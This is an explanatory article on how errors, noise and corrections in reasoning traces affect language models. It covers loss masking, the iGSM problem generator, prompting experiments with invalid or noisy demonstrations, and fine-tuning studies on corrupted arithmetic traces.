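# Training language models on reasoning traces that contain errors, noise and corrections

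## Reasoning traces and the ways they can be wrong

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought or a scratchpad, is the text a language model writes to work through a problem before answering. It may be three lines of arithmetic or many pages of attempts and revisions. Models do better on many kinds of problem when they write out their reasoning first, so developers train them on large collections of example traces, some from people or programs and many from other models.

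The reasoning traces used for training often contain mistakes. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual safeguard, in which developers sample several traces for each problem and keep the ones that end in the right answer. This filter ignores the steps, so a trace with faulty reasoning passes if its final answer is right.

The six traces below, all for the same problem, show what can go wrong. A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each, sells 9 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 3. How many bags does the baker fill?

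| Version | Steps | Stated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 9 = 15. 15 ÷ 3 = 5. | 5 |
| Local error | 4 × 6 = 27. 24 − 9 = 15. 15 ÷ 3 = 5. | 5 |
| Propagated error | 4 × 6 = 27. 27 − 9 = 18. 18 ÷ 3 = 6. | 6 |
| Error and correction | 4 × 6 = 27. That is wrong. 4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 9 = 15. 15 ÷ 3 = 5. | 5 |
| Wrong final answer only | 4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 9 = 15. 15 ÷ 3 = 5. | 8 |
| Trace of another problem | 8 + 14 = 22. 22 × 2 = 44. 44 − 4 = 40. | 5 |

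The local and the propagated error begin with the same false line, but the next line reads 24 in the local case, as if the slip had never happened, and 27 in the propagated case. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, call the first kind static noise and the second dynamic noise, after how each is made. For static noise, a program finishes a correct trace and then changes digits or deletes whole lines. For dynamic noise, the program changes a number while the computation is still running, and the change carries through to the steps that follow from it.

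A line can also be false in several ways. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, sort a model's own failed solutions into six types, which also apply to the baker example. The model may miscalculate (4 × 6 = 27), use a number that isn't in the problem (4 × 7), use the wrong operation (4 + 6), or use a number from the problem that belongs to another step (4 × 9). It may also add a needless operation or leave out a necessary one, such as the division into bags. Misra and colleagues then insert errors of these types into correct traces and recompute the later steps so that each error propagates. They also control the correctness of the steps and of the answer separately. One of their combinations, which is not in the table, is a propagated error followed by the correct answer, so that the steps lead to 6 but the text states 5.

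### What the model learns to predict

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single digits. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A training example consists of a problem *x* and a target text *y*, which contains the trace and then the answer. Training adjusts the model's weights, written θ, so as to lower a quantity called the loss:

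$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the target, *y*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and *y*₍<ₜ₎ is all the target tokens before it. A token that the model assigned probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one that it assigned 0.01 adds 4.6. The loss falls as the model assigns higher probability to the target tokens.

The loss sums over the tokens in both the steps and the answer. In the baker's correct trace, the final answer is one of about twenty tokens, so the steps have most of the influence on the weights. The formula also doesn't check whether a step is true. If the target contains the line 4 × 6 = 27, the loss falls when 27 becomes more probable after "4 × 6 =". Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) raise the resulting worry in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 2.2, that a model trained on mistakes followed by corrections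 might learn to make the mistakes.

Loss masking is the obvious precaution. It multiplies each term of the sum by a switch *m*ₜ, which is either 0 or 1. Han, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, write it this way:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

For the baker's fourth trace, the experimenter would set the switch to 0 on the tokens of "4 × 6 = 27" and to 1 everywhere else. This removes the false line from the sum, so the model isn't trained to write it. But the line stays in *y*₍<ₜ₎, the preceding text, so the model is still trained to predict the later tokens with the mistake in its context.

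Ye and colleagues ask whether training on the masked trace teaches the model anything beyond ordinary training on the correct step. Formally it does, because the model predicts the correct step from a different context. In the correct trace, the model learns to write 24 after "4 × 6 =", while in the masked trace it learns to write "That is wrong" after a false product, and then 24 in a context that already contains 27. Experiments are needed to determine whether this difference helps in practice.

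Experimenters also differ in which parts of a trace they mask. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, mask only the false step and train on both the admission of the error and the correction. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, take the first part of a failed attempt, mask all of it, and train only on a continuation that reaches the right answer.

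### Where traces enter

Traces can reach a model at four points, and the same flawed trace need not do the same thing at each.

Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged. The experimenter puts a few worked examples, called demonstrations, before the problem, and the model continues the text. Whatever the model picks up from the demonstrations affects its output only while they are in the prompt.

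Pretraining, the first and largest stage, starts from random weights and computes the loss over an enormous body of text. Nobody knows exactly which worked solutions a scrape of the internet contains, so several of the controlled experiments pretrain small models only on generated problems and their traces.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same loss to a smaller set of solutions, starting from a pretrained model. When another model, the teacher, wrote those solutions, the procedure is called distillation, and the model being trained is the student. Pretraining may already have exposed the student to the same arithmetic thousands of times, so a wrong multiplication result in the new data can affect it differently than it would a model trained only on that data.

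Reinforcement learning needs no example traces because the model writes its own. A program compares each final answer with the known one, and the update makes the successful traces more probable. Most of these experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of solutions to one problem and scores each against the group's average. Suppose that three of eight samples for the baker problem end in the correct answer, 5. Those three score above average, and the update makes all their tokens more probable, including those of any false step. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Semantics* that when the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rewards of this kind, a wrong trace that happened to reach the right answer received the same reward as a sound one. Some schemes score more than the answer. Han and colleagues, for instance, also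 reward the model for correctly judging whether its first attempt was right.

Reinforcement learning exposes a model to its own mistakes, whereas fine-tuning usually exposes it to mistakes from other sources. During supervised training, the preceding text always comes from the data, even where the model would have written something else. When the model works alone, it continues from its own text, including any mistakes. Inserted errors are those that an experimenter's program or another outside source puts into a trace, while on-policy errors are those the model itself makes when it generates. An error's origin determines its type, however realistic it looks. Misra and colleagues copy their error types from a model's real failures, and Wu and colleagues base theirs on mistakes they observed, but in both cases a program inserts the error. Chen and colleagues take the opening of an attempt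 that the model itself got wrong, so any error in it is on-policy. However, their method does not locate the error, and an opening that stops halfway may end before the error occurs.

### A right answer and a valid trace

Experiments on flawed traces measure answer accuracy and trace validity, which are easy to confuse. Answer accuracy is the share of problems with a correct final answer, regardless of whether the steps are correct. Trace validity requires every step to follow from the problem and the earlier steps.

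The baker's six traces show that a trace can have a right answer without being valid, or be valid without having a right answer. The trace with the local error is invalid but has the right answer, as does the trace of another problem, where the mismatch is more blatant. The fifth version has flawless steps and a wrong answer. The fourth passes a checker that skips withdrawn steps but fails one that counts them, so its validity is a matter of convention.

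Validity is much harder to measure of the two. People can disagree about whether one sentence of ordinary prose follows from the last, and a language model used as a judge also makes errors. Some researchers therefore use artificial problems whose steps a program can check. Valmeekam and colleagues use mazes, where the trace is the log of a standard search algorithm. For school mathematics, the common choice is iGSM, a problem generator modeled on GSM8K, a well-known collection of grade-school word problems. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced iGSM in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 2.1.

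### iGSM

An iGSM problem states several named quantities in random order and asks for one more. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example, reworded here in plainer English than the generator's: Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees. Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the gut). Each estuary has 2 walruses. Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea. How many organs does a salt marsh have?

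The zoology is absurd on purpose, since nothing outside the problem helps to solve it. The reference trace gives each quantity a sentence and a randomly chosen letter, beginning "Define Manatee's Ileum as w; so w = 18". Set out as a table, it reads:

| Quantity | Letter | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | w | 18 |
| Manatees per salt marsh | A | 3 + w = 3 + 18 = 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | Q | A = 21 |
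| Organs per manatee | m | Q + w = 21 + 18 = 16 |
| Organs per salt marsh | z | A × m = 21 × 16 = 14 |

All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that only the remainder after division by 23 is kept. For example, 21 + 18 is 39, which leaves a remainder of 16. Every value lies between 0 and 22, so large numbers never add difficulty.

The problem has an underlying dependency graph, a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to every quantity computed from it. Arrows run from w and Q to m, and from A and m to z. A correct solution has to compute the quantities in the order of the arrows, so w comes first here and z last. No path leads from the walruses to the quantity the question asks for, so the reference trace leaves them out. No sentence of the problem mentions the last two quantities, so the solver has to infer that a manatee's organs are its glands and its ilea together.

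Difficulty is measured by op, the number of operations in the necessary computation. Setting a constant or copying a value counts as one operation, and so does each addition, subtraction or multiplication of two numbers, so a sum of three quantities counts as two. The manatee problem has op = 5. In the standard version, models train on problems with op up to 15 and are tested on problems with op from 20 to 23. These tests are out of distribution because every problem in them needs more operations than any training problem. A harder version uses op up to 21 for training and 28 to 32 for testing. Ye and colleagues also use different solution skeletons for training and testing, so that no test problem is a training problem with new names and numbers.

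Since the generator keeps the graph, a program can check any trace that follows the format. The checker of Puduppully and colleagues reads the trace and verifies four things:

- every letter a step uses already has a definition;
- each quantity draws on exactly the inputs that the graph prescribes;
- the arithmetic is right modulo 23;
- the trace ends by defining the quantity in the question.

It compares the stated answer with the true one separately. Writing 21 × 16 = 15 fails on arithmetic. A subtler failure is to compute the organs per manatee as A + w instead of Q + w. Both A and Q equal 21, so every later number and the final answer of 14 are correct, but the trace is invalid because the step adds marsh manatees to ilea.

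The checker can also accept faulty traces, because it verifies which inputs a step uses but not how the step combines them. Puduppully and colleagues describe a problem where an enclosure has 7 crocodiles with 0 bones each and 1 lizard with 8 bones. The model multiplied 7 by 8 and 1 by 0. The checker passed the trace as valid because the model had used all the right quantities and made no arithmetic errors, even though its answer was 22 and the correct answer was 20.

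iGSM also makes it easy to manufacture mistakes with perfect corrections. A typical reasoning error here is to skip ahead, for example by starting a sentence about the organs per manatee before the glands have a value. Ye and colleagues, in Part 2.2, insert such premature openings on purpose, follow each with a special token that signals a withdrawal, and then give the right step. Training traces of this sort, an error and at once its replacement, are called retry data.

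### What is there to learn from a step?

If a model learns to reason well from correct steps and badly from incorrect ones, as one would expect, then training on the baker's flawed traces should harm its reasoning roughly in proportion to the flaws. If the training does little harm, we need another explanation of what the model was learning from the steps.

A model might learn facts from a trace, such as that 4 × 6 is 24, in which case a false product in the data would teach it something false. It might also learn the procedure, which here is to multiply, subtract and then divide. A trace can follow that procedure with wrong numbers, as even the one with the propagated error in the baker's table does, but adding the trays to the rolls would break it. The model could also learn order, meaning that each quantity is computed before any step needs it. A trace can follow this order when its numbers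 are wrong, and can break it even if every line is true.

The remaining candidates depend less on the content of the steps. The model may learn a format of short equations followed by an answer in a fixed place, which another problem's trace would teach just as well. It may gain extra computation, because a model runs its whole network once for every token it writes, so a longer text before the answer means more processing. Havrilla and Iyer describe this as one of several roles the steps play. Or the model may learn to retry by withdrawing a bad line and writing a better one, though a trace without errors contains no example of this.

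More than one of these answers can be right, and a single corruption usually affects more than one of them. Changing 24 to 27 and carrying the error forward makes a fact wrong but leaves the procedure, order and format intact. Swapping in another problem's trace removes the procedure this problem needs, though the arithmetic in each line may still be correct.

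## Prompts whose worked examples reason badly

The easiest way to tell these possibilities apart is to put flawed traces in a prompt, which requires no training. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, began with two standard sets of demonstrations, one of eight arithmetic problems for GSM8K and one of four factual questions for Bamboogle. Each of Bamboogle's 125 questions, such as one asking for the grandchild of a given king, requires chaining several facts. They rewrote every trace by hand, keeping the opening sentences, which restate the question, and replacing the rest with steps that neither follow from the question nor lead to the answer.

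One of the arithmetic demonstrations asks how many chocolates are left if Leah has 32, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. Lightly reworded, its two versions are:

| Valid steps | Invalid steps |
|---|---|
| Leah had 32 and her sister had 42. | Leah had 32 and her sister had 42. |
| Together that makes 32 + 42 = 74. | So the sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah. |
| They ate 35, which left 74 − 35 = 39. | They ate 35, and 10 + 35 = 45, which left 45 − 6 = 39. |
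| The answer is 39. | The answer is 39. |

Every calculation in the invalid version is correct, but the difference between the sisters' amounts is irrelevant, the 6 has no basis, and anyone who used this method on another problem would get it wrong. The final answer is still right, as it is in seven of the eight arithmetic demonstrations.

Wang and colleagues tested four models on 800 GSM8K problems: two OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family, Google's PaLM, and Flan-PaLM, which is PaLM fine-tuned on step-by-step solutions to this sort of problem. The table gives answer accuracy in percent.

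| Model | Answers only | Valid steps | Invalid steps | Steps out of order | Steps unrelated to the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4 | 48.5 | 39.5 | 23.1 | 11.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 31.0 | 16.2 |
| PaLM | 15.0 | 37.0 | 31.8 | 24.1 | 16.4 |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 64.2 | 64.5 |

Wang and colleagues summarize their result by saying that prompts with invalid steps keep 80 to 90% of the performance of prompts with valid ones. That figure is a little generous, since text-davinci-002 reaches 32% of that performance with no steps at all. A fairer comparison counts only the improvement over prompts that show answers without steps. Invalid steps still provide most of that improvement, adding 24.1 points compared with 33.1 for valid steps, or 73% as much. On Bamboogle the share is 76%.

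The model also didn't imitate the bad reasoning. When it reached a right answer after invalid demonstrations, its steps were almost always sound. Wang and colleagues point out that this is a kind of failure if the task was to copy the examples' bad reasoning.

### Order and relevance

For the last two columns of the table, Wang and colleagues rewrote the valid traces in other ways. They destroyed the order by shuffling the numbers and the phrases, so that the trace describes Leah and her sister eating their chocolates before it describes them having any. They destroyed relevance by answering the question about chocolates with a trace that uses numbers not in the question and works out how long Patricia's hair must be before she donates some.

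Both rewrites hurt performance far more than invalid reasoning did. With irrelevant steps in its demonstrations, text-davinci-002 did worse than with no steps. In 15 of the 20 outputs that Wang and colleagues read, it wrote about something other than the problem, often cats and dogs or passengers and buses. So the model does copy some properties of a demonstration, such as irrelevance to the question, though it had not copied invalid reasoning.

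The relevance test confounds irrelevance with wrong answers. Changing the numbers in the steps also changed the final answer, to 21 in the chocolate question, so the demonstrations were incorrect as well as off the subject. Accuracy was 32.8% when Wang and colleagues changed only the story and 27.5% when they changed only the numbers. Irrelevance is harmful on its own, but the wrong answers may explain some of the fall to 11.0%.

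### False equations and harder tasks

A few months earlier, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, had divided demonstrations into symbols (numbers, names, dates), patterns (equations or recurring sentence forms) and the remaining text, and altered one at a time. Their main model, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM, solved 10.1% of GSM8K when the demonstrations gave only answers and 27.4% when they included ordinary traces. Replacing the numbers in the traces with Greek letters lowered accuracy to 25.7%, and using false equations, such as 5 + 3 = 7, lowered it to 24.4%. Deleting the words and keeping only the equations lowered it to 10.0%.

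The results on the sports task were very different. The model has to judge whether a sentence such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" is plausible. The trace names the player's sport, then the sport that the activity belongs to, and the answer is yes if the two match. Ordinary traces raised accuracy from 71.1% to 93.7%, but with a wrong sport in the traces it fell to 46.0%, slightly below chance. This is probably because the task consists entirely of comparing the two sports. A GSM8K demonstration with a false sum still shows the method, and the model can do its own sums, whereas a wrong sport can make the example contradict the rule it is meant to illustrate.

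Critics objected that these experiments covered few tasks and that those tasks were easy. In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) therefore used BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks on which earlier language models had not beaten the average human rater. They prompted Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on code, with three demonstrations per task and tested it on roughly 200 to 250 questions per task. One demonstration asks for the value of "not (not not True)". The valid trace works outward from the inner bracket, while the invalid trace starts from the claim that English forbids multiple negatives and strikes out the surplus ones. Both reach the correct answer, False.

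Averaged over the 23 tasks, prompts with valid traces did best, those with invalid traces came close behind, and those with only answers came last. The ranking varied from task to task, and Codex was the only model they tested. They also found errors in the published prompts for at least three of the tasks, which other researchers had been using as examples of good reasoning. In one, −41 changes to −61 during a multiplication by −3, but the trace still has 123, the correct product for −41.

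### A right and a wrong explanation together

Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tried to make errors useful by labeling them. Each of their demonstrations has a correct explanation followed by a wrong one, marked as wrong. In one example, James writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year. The correct explanation computes 3 × 2 = 6, 6 × 2 = 12 and 12 × 52 = 624. The wrong one has the same three equations in a different order and concludes that he writes 12 pages a year. A program can make wrong explanations like this one by shuffling the numbers and equations of a correct trace.

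With four demonstrations, GPT-3.5-Turbo went from 69.2% to 79.0% on GSM8K and from 40.8% to 56.8% on Bamboogle. Chia and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model learning which mistakes to avoid.

That explanation is doubtful, because the kind of mistake made little difference. In a preliminary test on GSM8K, all five kinds of wrong explanation helped, with results between 76.0% and 80.2%. Plausible but illogical steps like those in the chocolate example helped least. Irrelevant stories such as the one about Patricia's hair helped most, though GPT-3.5 probably didn't need a warning against that kind of mistake. The ordinary prompt may also have been a weak baseline. On SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems, ordinary traces scored 67.2%, below the 69.3% for answers alone, while the contrastive prompt scored 81.6%.

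### Demonstrations as a cue

Wang and colleagues explain their results by arguing that the model learns to solve word problems in pretraining, and that the demonstrations only show what kind of output to produce: several ordered steps about the question, followed by the answer. An invalid trace shows this as well as a valid one does, but a scrambled or irrelevant trace shows a different kind of output, and the model's output changes accordingly.

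The comparison between models supports this. Flan-PaLM, which had been trained directly on such solutions, scored about 64% however Wang and colleagues altered the steps. The newer text-davinci-003 lost 3.0 points when the steps were invalid, while its predecessor lost 9.0.

But GSM8K can't show what happens when a model lacks the skill. If the account is right, a model that has to learn the procedure from the demonstrations should perform much worse when the demonstrations are wrong.

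### When the procedure is unfamiliar

*Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2024) presents NoRa, a benchmark that includes such cases. One of its tasks is addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries once it reaches nine. For 86 + 57, a clean trace adds 6 and 7 to get 13, writes down the remainder 4, carries 1, and continues to the answer 154.

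Zhou and colleagues keep all the correct steps and insert extra ones. An irrelevant insertion may be a remark about the number of oceans. An inaccurate one looks like part of the calculation, such as "13 + 8 = 21" straight after 6 + 7 = 13. The next step continues from 13, so these errors are local and the final answer is always right. For the base-9 task, the light, medium and heavy versions add 2, 4 and 6 such steps to the original 8. The table gives GPT-3.5's percentage accuracy with three demonstrations that contain inaccurate insertions.

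| Task | No demonstrations | Clean | Light noise | Medium noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-9 addition | 7.2 | 46.4 | 23.2 | 10.1 | 6.0 |
| Base-11 addition | 5.5 | 23.9 | 14.0 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Translating commands into action sequences | 8.8 | 32.7 | 29.1 | 26.1 | 22.7 |
| Family relations | 40.0 | 45.7 | 36.7 | 33.4 | 28.3 |

On base-9 addition, heavy noise eliminated the benefit of the demonstrations. Irrelevant remarks at the same level did much less damage, leaving accuracy at 26.6%. With clean traces, accuracy rose from 24.8% with one demonstration to 50.5% with five, but with heavy noise it fell from 11.3% to 5.7%. Gemini-Pro learned the method far better from clean traces, reaching 88.0% accuracy, but medium noise lowered that by 66.8 points.

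Zhou and colleagues also swapped the clean base-9 traces among the demonstrations, so that each question had the steps of a different sum. Accuracy was still 34.5% with these mismatched traces, which still showed how to add in base 9.

These numbers fit the main point of the cue account, since the damage was greatest where the model had to learn the method from the prompt, but two results fit less well. GPT-3.5 could already work out 40% of the family relations unaided, and noisy demonstrations lowered that to 28.3%. If the demonstrations had only indicated a format, the model should not have lost a skill it already had. Command translation, in contrast, suffered less than the account predicts. The model was almost as bad at it without help as at base-9 addition, yet it kept more than half of its gain under heavy noise. Familiarity with the task explains part of the pattern, and how much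 an inserted line looks like a step worth copying probably explains another part.

Asking the model to review and correct its own answers helped little, but giving it one clean demonstration helped much more. Zhou and colleagues propose a method in which the model sees a clean trace beside each noisy one and rewrites the noisy one to match. A program discards rewrites that change the answer. The model then solves the test problem several times, and a vote among its solutions decides the final answer. This raised base-9 accuracy under heavy noise from 6.0% to 48.4%. Some of that gain comes from the voting, because the method also raised accuracy with clean traces, from 46.4% to 60.7%.

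### Whether newer models need demonstrations

All of these experiments used models from 2022 to early 2024, for which worked examples made a large difference. In school mathematics, they no longer do. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, among others, on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step. The stronger models did as well or better without worked examples in most settings, while older and smaller ones, such as Llama 2 7B, still gained from them. These results came after correcting the grading script, which had made worked examples seem to help on GSM8K because it took the last number in the output as the answer and often missed the one that the model had put in a box.

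Cheng and colleagues then replaced half the tokens in the demonstrations with "XXX", and in most settings accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that strong models largely ignore the demonstrations, but their error counts suggest otherwise. Llama 3.1 8B scored almost the same on GSM8K with eight demonstrations as with none, but the demonstrations changed which problems it got wrong, with 92 errors occurring only without them and 91 only with them.

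*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how much of a demonstration's effect can be formatting. With one GSM8K demonstration, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in the dataset's own notation, and 86.9% when a follow-up prompt asked the model for its answer. With sixteen demonstrations, the first figure rose to 81.1% because the extra examples had taught the model where to put the answer, while the second fell slightly, to 84.5%. With no demonstrations, the model scored 88.6%. Mathstral, a model specialized in mathematics, scored 83.8% without demonstrations and at most 74.2% with examples from the dataset. It did about as well with examples it wrote itself as with none, so the unfamiliar style of the dataset's solutions seems to account for most of the loss.

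Even excellent worked examples can harm models trained to produce long reasoning. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, took DeepSeek-R1's traces for problems similar to each test question and put them in the prompts of five smaller reasoning models. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult high-school competition, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. The models mistook the new problem for the old one and copied its steps, or failed to carry over the strategy that would have helped. The demonstrations became useful when the model first had to compare the two problems and write down which techniques transferred, then solve the new one without seeing the trace. This method raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the AIME from 34.0% to 48.0%.

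In 2022, text-davinci-002 gained 33 points from worked examples with valid steps, so Wang, Min and colleagues could measure how much of that gain was lost when the steps were invalid. If valid examples don't improve a model's results, invalid ones may do equally well simply because there is no gain to lose, so a tie between them is not evidence that the model tolerates bad reasoning.

Current models still learn from examples when a task is new to them. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), models had to track positions in a graph whose points were named after fruits and name the point two steps to the right, without writing out any reasoning. Accuracy rose substantially with the number of demonstrations, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% with 32 of them. Those demonstrations were correct and contained no reasoning traces. Repeating NoRa's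 experiment would bring the older findings up to date if it used a procedure that today's models don't already know, which may rule out base-9 addition.

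## Random errors in arithmetic traces

A training set can contain thousands of traces, compared with a handful in a prompt. If the errors are random, they differ from trace to trace while the correct steps recur, so training may be able to separate the two. Havrilla and Iyer, who drew the distinction between static and dynamic noise, tested this in early 2024 by fine-tuning Pythia-410m, an open language model with 410 million parameters, on corrupted arithmetic traces.

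A program did each calculation by the schoolbook method and wrote down every variable that changed. In this format, the trace for 8 + 7 is:

```
x = 8, y = 7
res = 0
carry = 0
digx = 8
digy = 7
x = 0
y = 0
ds = 1 5
res = 5
carry = 1
res = 1 5
```

Here digx and digy are the digits in the current column, x and y are what remains of the two numbers after removing those digits, ds is the sum of the column, and res is the result so far. The spaces make the model read each digit as a separate token. In a test on five-digit addition without traces, accuracy was 94% with the spaces and 25% without them.

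The other tasks were subtraction, multiplication, division, a mixture of all four operations, and finding the median of a list. For the median, the program sorts the list and takes the middle number, or averages the two middle numbers if the list has an even length. For each task the model made ten passes over 20,000 examples and then faced 1,000 new problems of the same kind. Undamaged traces gave these accuracies, in percent:

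| Task | Answers only | Clean traces |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, up to 10 digits | 97.2 | 100 |
| Subtraction, up to 10 digits | 97.9 | 100 |
| Multiplication, up to 5 digits | 39.6 | 90.7 |
| Division, up to 5 digits | 75.7 | 92.5 |
| All four operations mixed | 60.4 | 95.8 |
| Median of up to 10 numbers | 30.6 | 97.0 |

Havrilla and Iyer separately controlled the share of examples with any noise and the intensity of the noise within an affected example. Intensity is the chance that the program changes any given digit for flipped digits, deletes any given line for deleted lines, or scrambles a newly created number for propagated errors. The numbers in the question were always correct.

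### Flipped digits

Flipping digits in the training traces had almost no effect on how well the model learned addition. Accuracy stayed at 100% as long as part of the dataset was clean. This is less surprising given that 1,000 clean traces were enough to teach the model addition perfectly, and a dataset of 20,000 still contains that many when 95% of its traces are noisy. But the model also learned addition perfectly when every trace was noisy and 70% of all digits were wrong, though it learned nothing when 90% were wrong.

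Training on answers alone was far less robust to noise. Accuracy fell linearly as the share of noisy examples grew, reaching zero when all of them were noisy. The intensity of the noise made little difference.

A simple calculation, which is not from Havrilla and Iyer, shows how a model can learn from digits that are mostly wrong. Suppose the correct digit at some point in a trace is 7, and that a flip always replaces it with one of the other nine digits, each equally likely. If the flip rate is *p*, the training data show a 7 with probability 1 − *p* and each wrong digit with probability *p*/9. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these frequencies. The 7 therefore remains the model's most probable digit as long as

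$$1 - p > \frac{p}{9}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p < 0.9$$

At a flip probability of 0.9, all ten digits are equally common and the label carries no information. If a flip can draw any of the ten digits, it sometimes returns the original, so 7 remains the most common digit unless every digit is redrawn. The table gives the probabilities under both rules.

| Flip rate | Correct digit, if flips always change it | Each wrong digit | Correct digit, if flips may return it | Each wrong digit |
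|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The model benefits from this only if it writes its most probable digit. If it sampled digits in proportion to their probabilities, it would reproduce the noise and get 70% of the digits wrong.

Havrilla and Iyer do not say which rule their program used. Failure at 0.9 fits the first rule exactly, but in one place they also describe addition as collapsing starting at 0.75, and in another at 0.8. At 0.75 the correct digit is still at least three times as common as any other, so missing information can't explain a collapse there.

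Adding one column involves two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes only 200 possible cases. At about seven columns per sum, 20,000 sums provide some 140,000 columns, or roughly 700 labels per case, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the failure either. The model probably fails first at telling which case it is looking at, because the digits and carries it reads in the trace are as corrupted as the ones it has to predict. Havrilla and Iyer similarly suggest that the model runs out of clean earlier steps to rely on.

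Averaging should in principle also overcome the errors when a model trains on answers alone, since the correct digit is still the most common label. But the first digit of a ten-digit sum can depend on every digit of both numbers, so the model has almost no matching examples to average over until it has learned the column rule, which the answers don't show. The answer-only models also made 100 passes over their data, ten times as many as the others, which gave them more opportunity to memorize wrong answers.

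Havrilla and Iyer attribute the robustness of traces to the model predicting each token from several earlier ones, so that the correct ones outweigh a wrong one. In an earlier, related experiment, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023, *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*) trained NanoGPT, a model of 10.6 million parameters, from scratch on three-digit sums whose answers were written backwards, units first. At test time they replaced the first two digits of the answer with random wrong ones and had the model supply the third. The third digit was exactly right 81% of the time and never off by more than 1. The model was evidently adding the hundreds digits from the question, and the wrong digits affected only the carry. Its training data contained no noise, so a model can learn to do this without training on noisy examples.

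### Steps that hide some of the work

Median finding was less robust than addition. Accuracy hardly fell with 25% of digits flipped, but at higher flip rates it dropped to about 50% as the noisy share of the dataset approached 100%. The model could still sort a list and copy out the middle number. It failed mostly on lists of even length, where it had to add the two middle numbers and divide by two.

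In mixed arithmetic, most failures came from additions and subtractions inside multiplication and division problems. To save space, the traces for those problems skip the column-by-column work for those steps. In the trace for 24 × 8, for instance, the program multiplies 2 by 8 to get 16, then adds the carry of 3 and writes 19 on the next line without showing the addition. With larger numbers, a single line may contain a whole multi-digit addition.

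This fits the averaging account. The same digits come up hundreds of times in the columns of addition traces, whereas a hidden addition of two five-digit numbers almost never repeats. Only about half of the median traces contain a halving, and none contains more than one. The model therefore has far fewer noisy labels to average for each thing it has to learn. The task is also harder, since the model must do several operations before it writes the next token.

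Longer calculations also suffer because errors at each step can add up. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) proves that the expected error in a final answer is at most the sum of the errors at the individual steps, multiplied by a factor that doesn't depend on the number of steps. It also constructs a task where the final error grows in proportion to that sum. If noisy training leaves a model with a 1% chance of error per step, and every error reaches the answer, a five-step trace goes wrong about 5% of the time and a fifty-step trace about 40%.

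### Deleted lines

Deleting lines from the traces again did little harm to accuracy on addition until every example was affected. At that point, deleting most of the lines did more harm than deleting all of them. Accuracy fell to its lowest point, 60%, when each line had a 75% chance of being deleted, but it was 91% when all the lines were deleted.

Havrilla and Iyer attribute this to variety. If nine of a trace's twelve lines are deleted, the remaining three can be any of 220 combinations, and the model has to predict the next line without knowing which lines remain. If all twelve are deleted, every example is a question followed by an answer, and the model can learn to add directly. Partial traces also teach the model to jump to an answer from a half-finished calculation, which neither complete traces nor bare answers do.

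The most harmful error rate varied by task. It was 50% for median finding, and across tasks Havrilla and Iyer put it at about 50% in one passage and 70% in another. Errors hurt sorting more than addition, probably because the next step in a sort depends on comparisons that may no longer be available to the model, while addition always proceeds to the next column.

### Errors that carry forward

Propagated errors were the most harmful. When every example contained them, an intensity above 0.5 reduced accuracy to zero on all three tasks that Havrilla and Iyer tested: addition, mixed arithmetic and median finding. In median finding, an intensity above 0.3 stopped the model from learning how to halve a number, or even when to.

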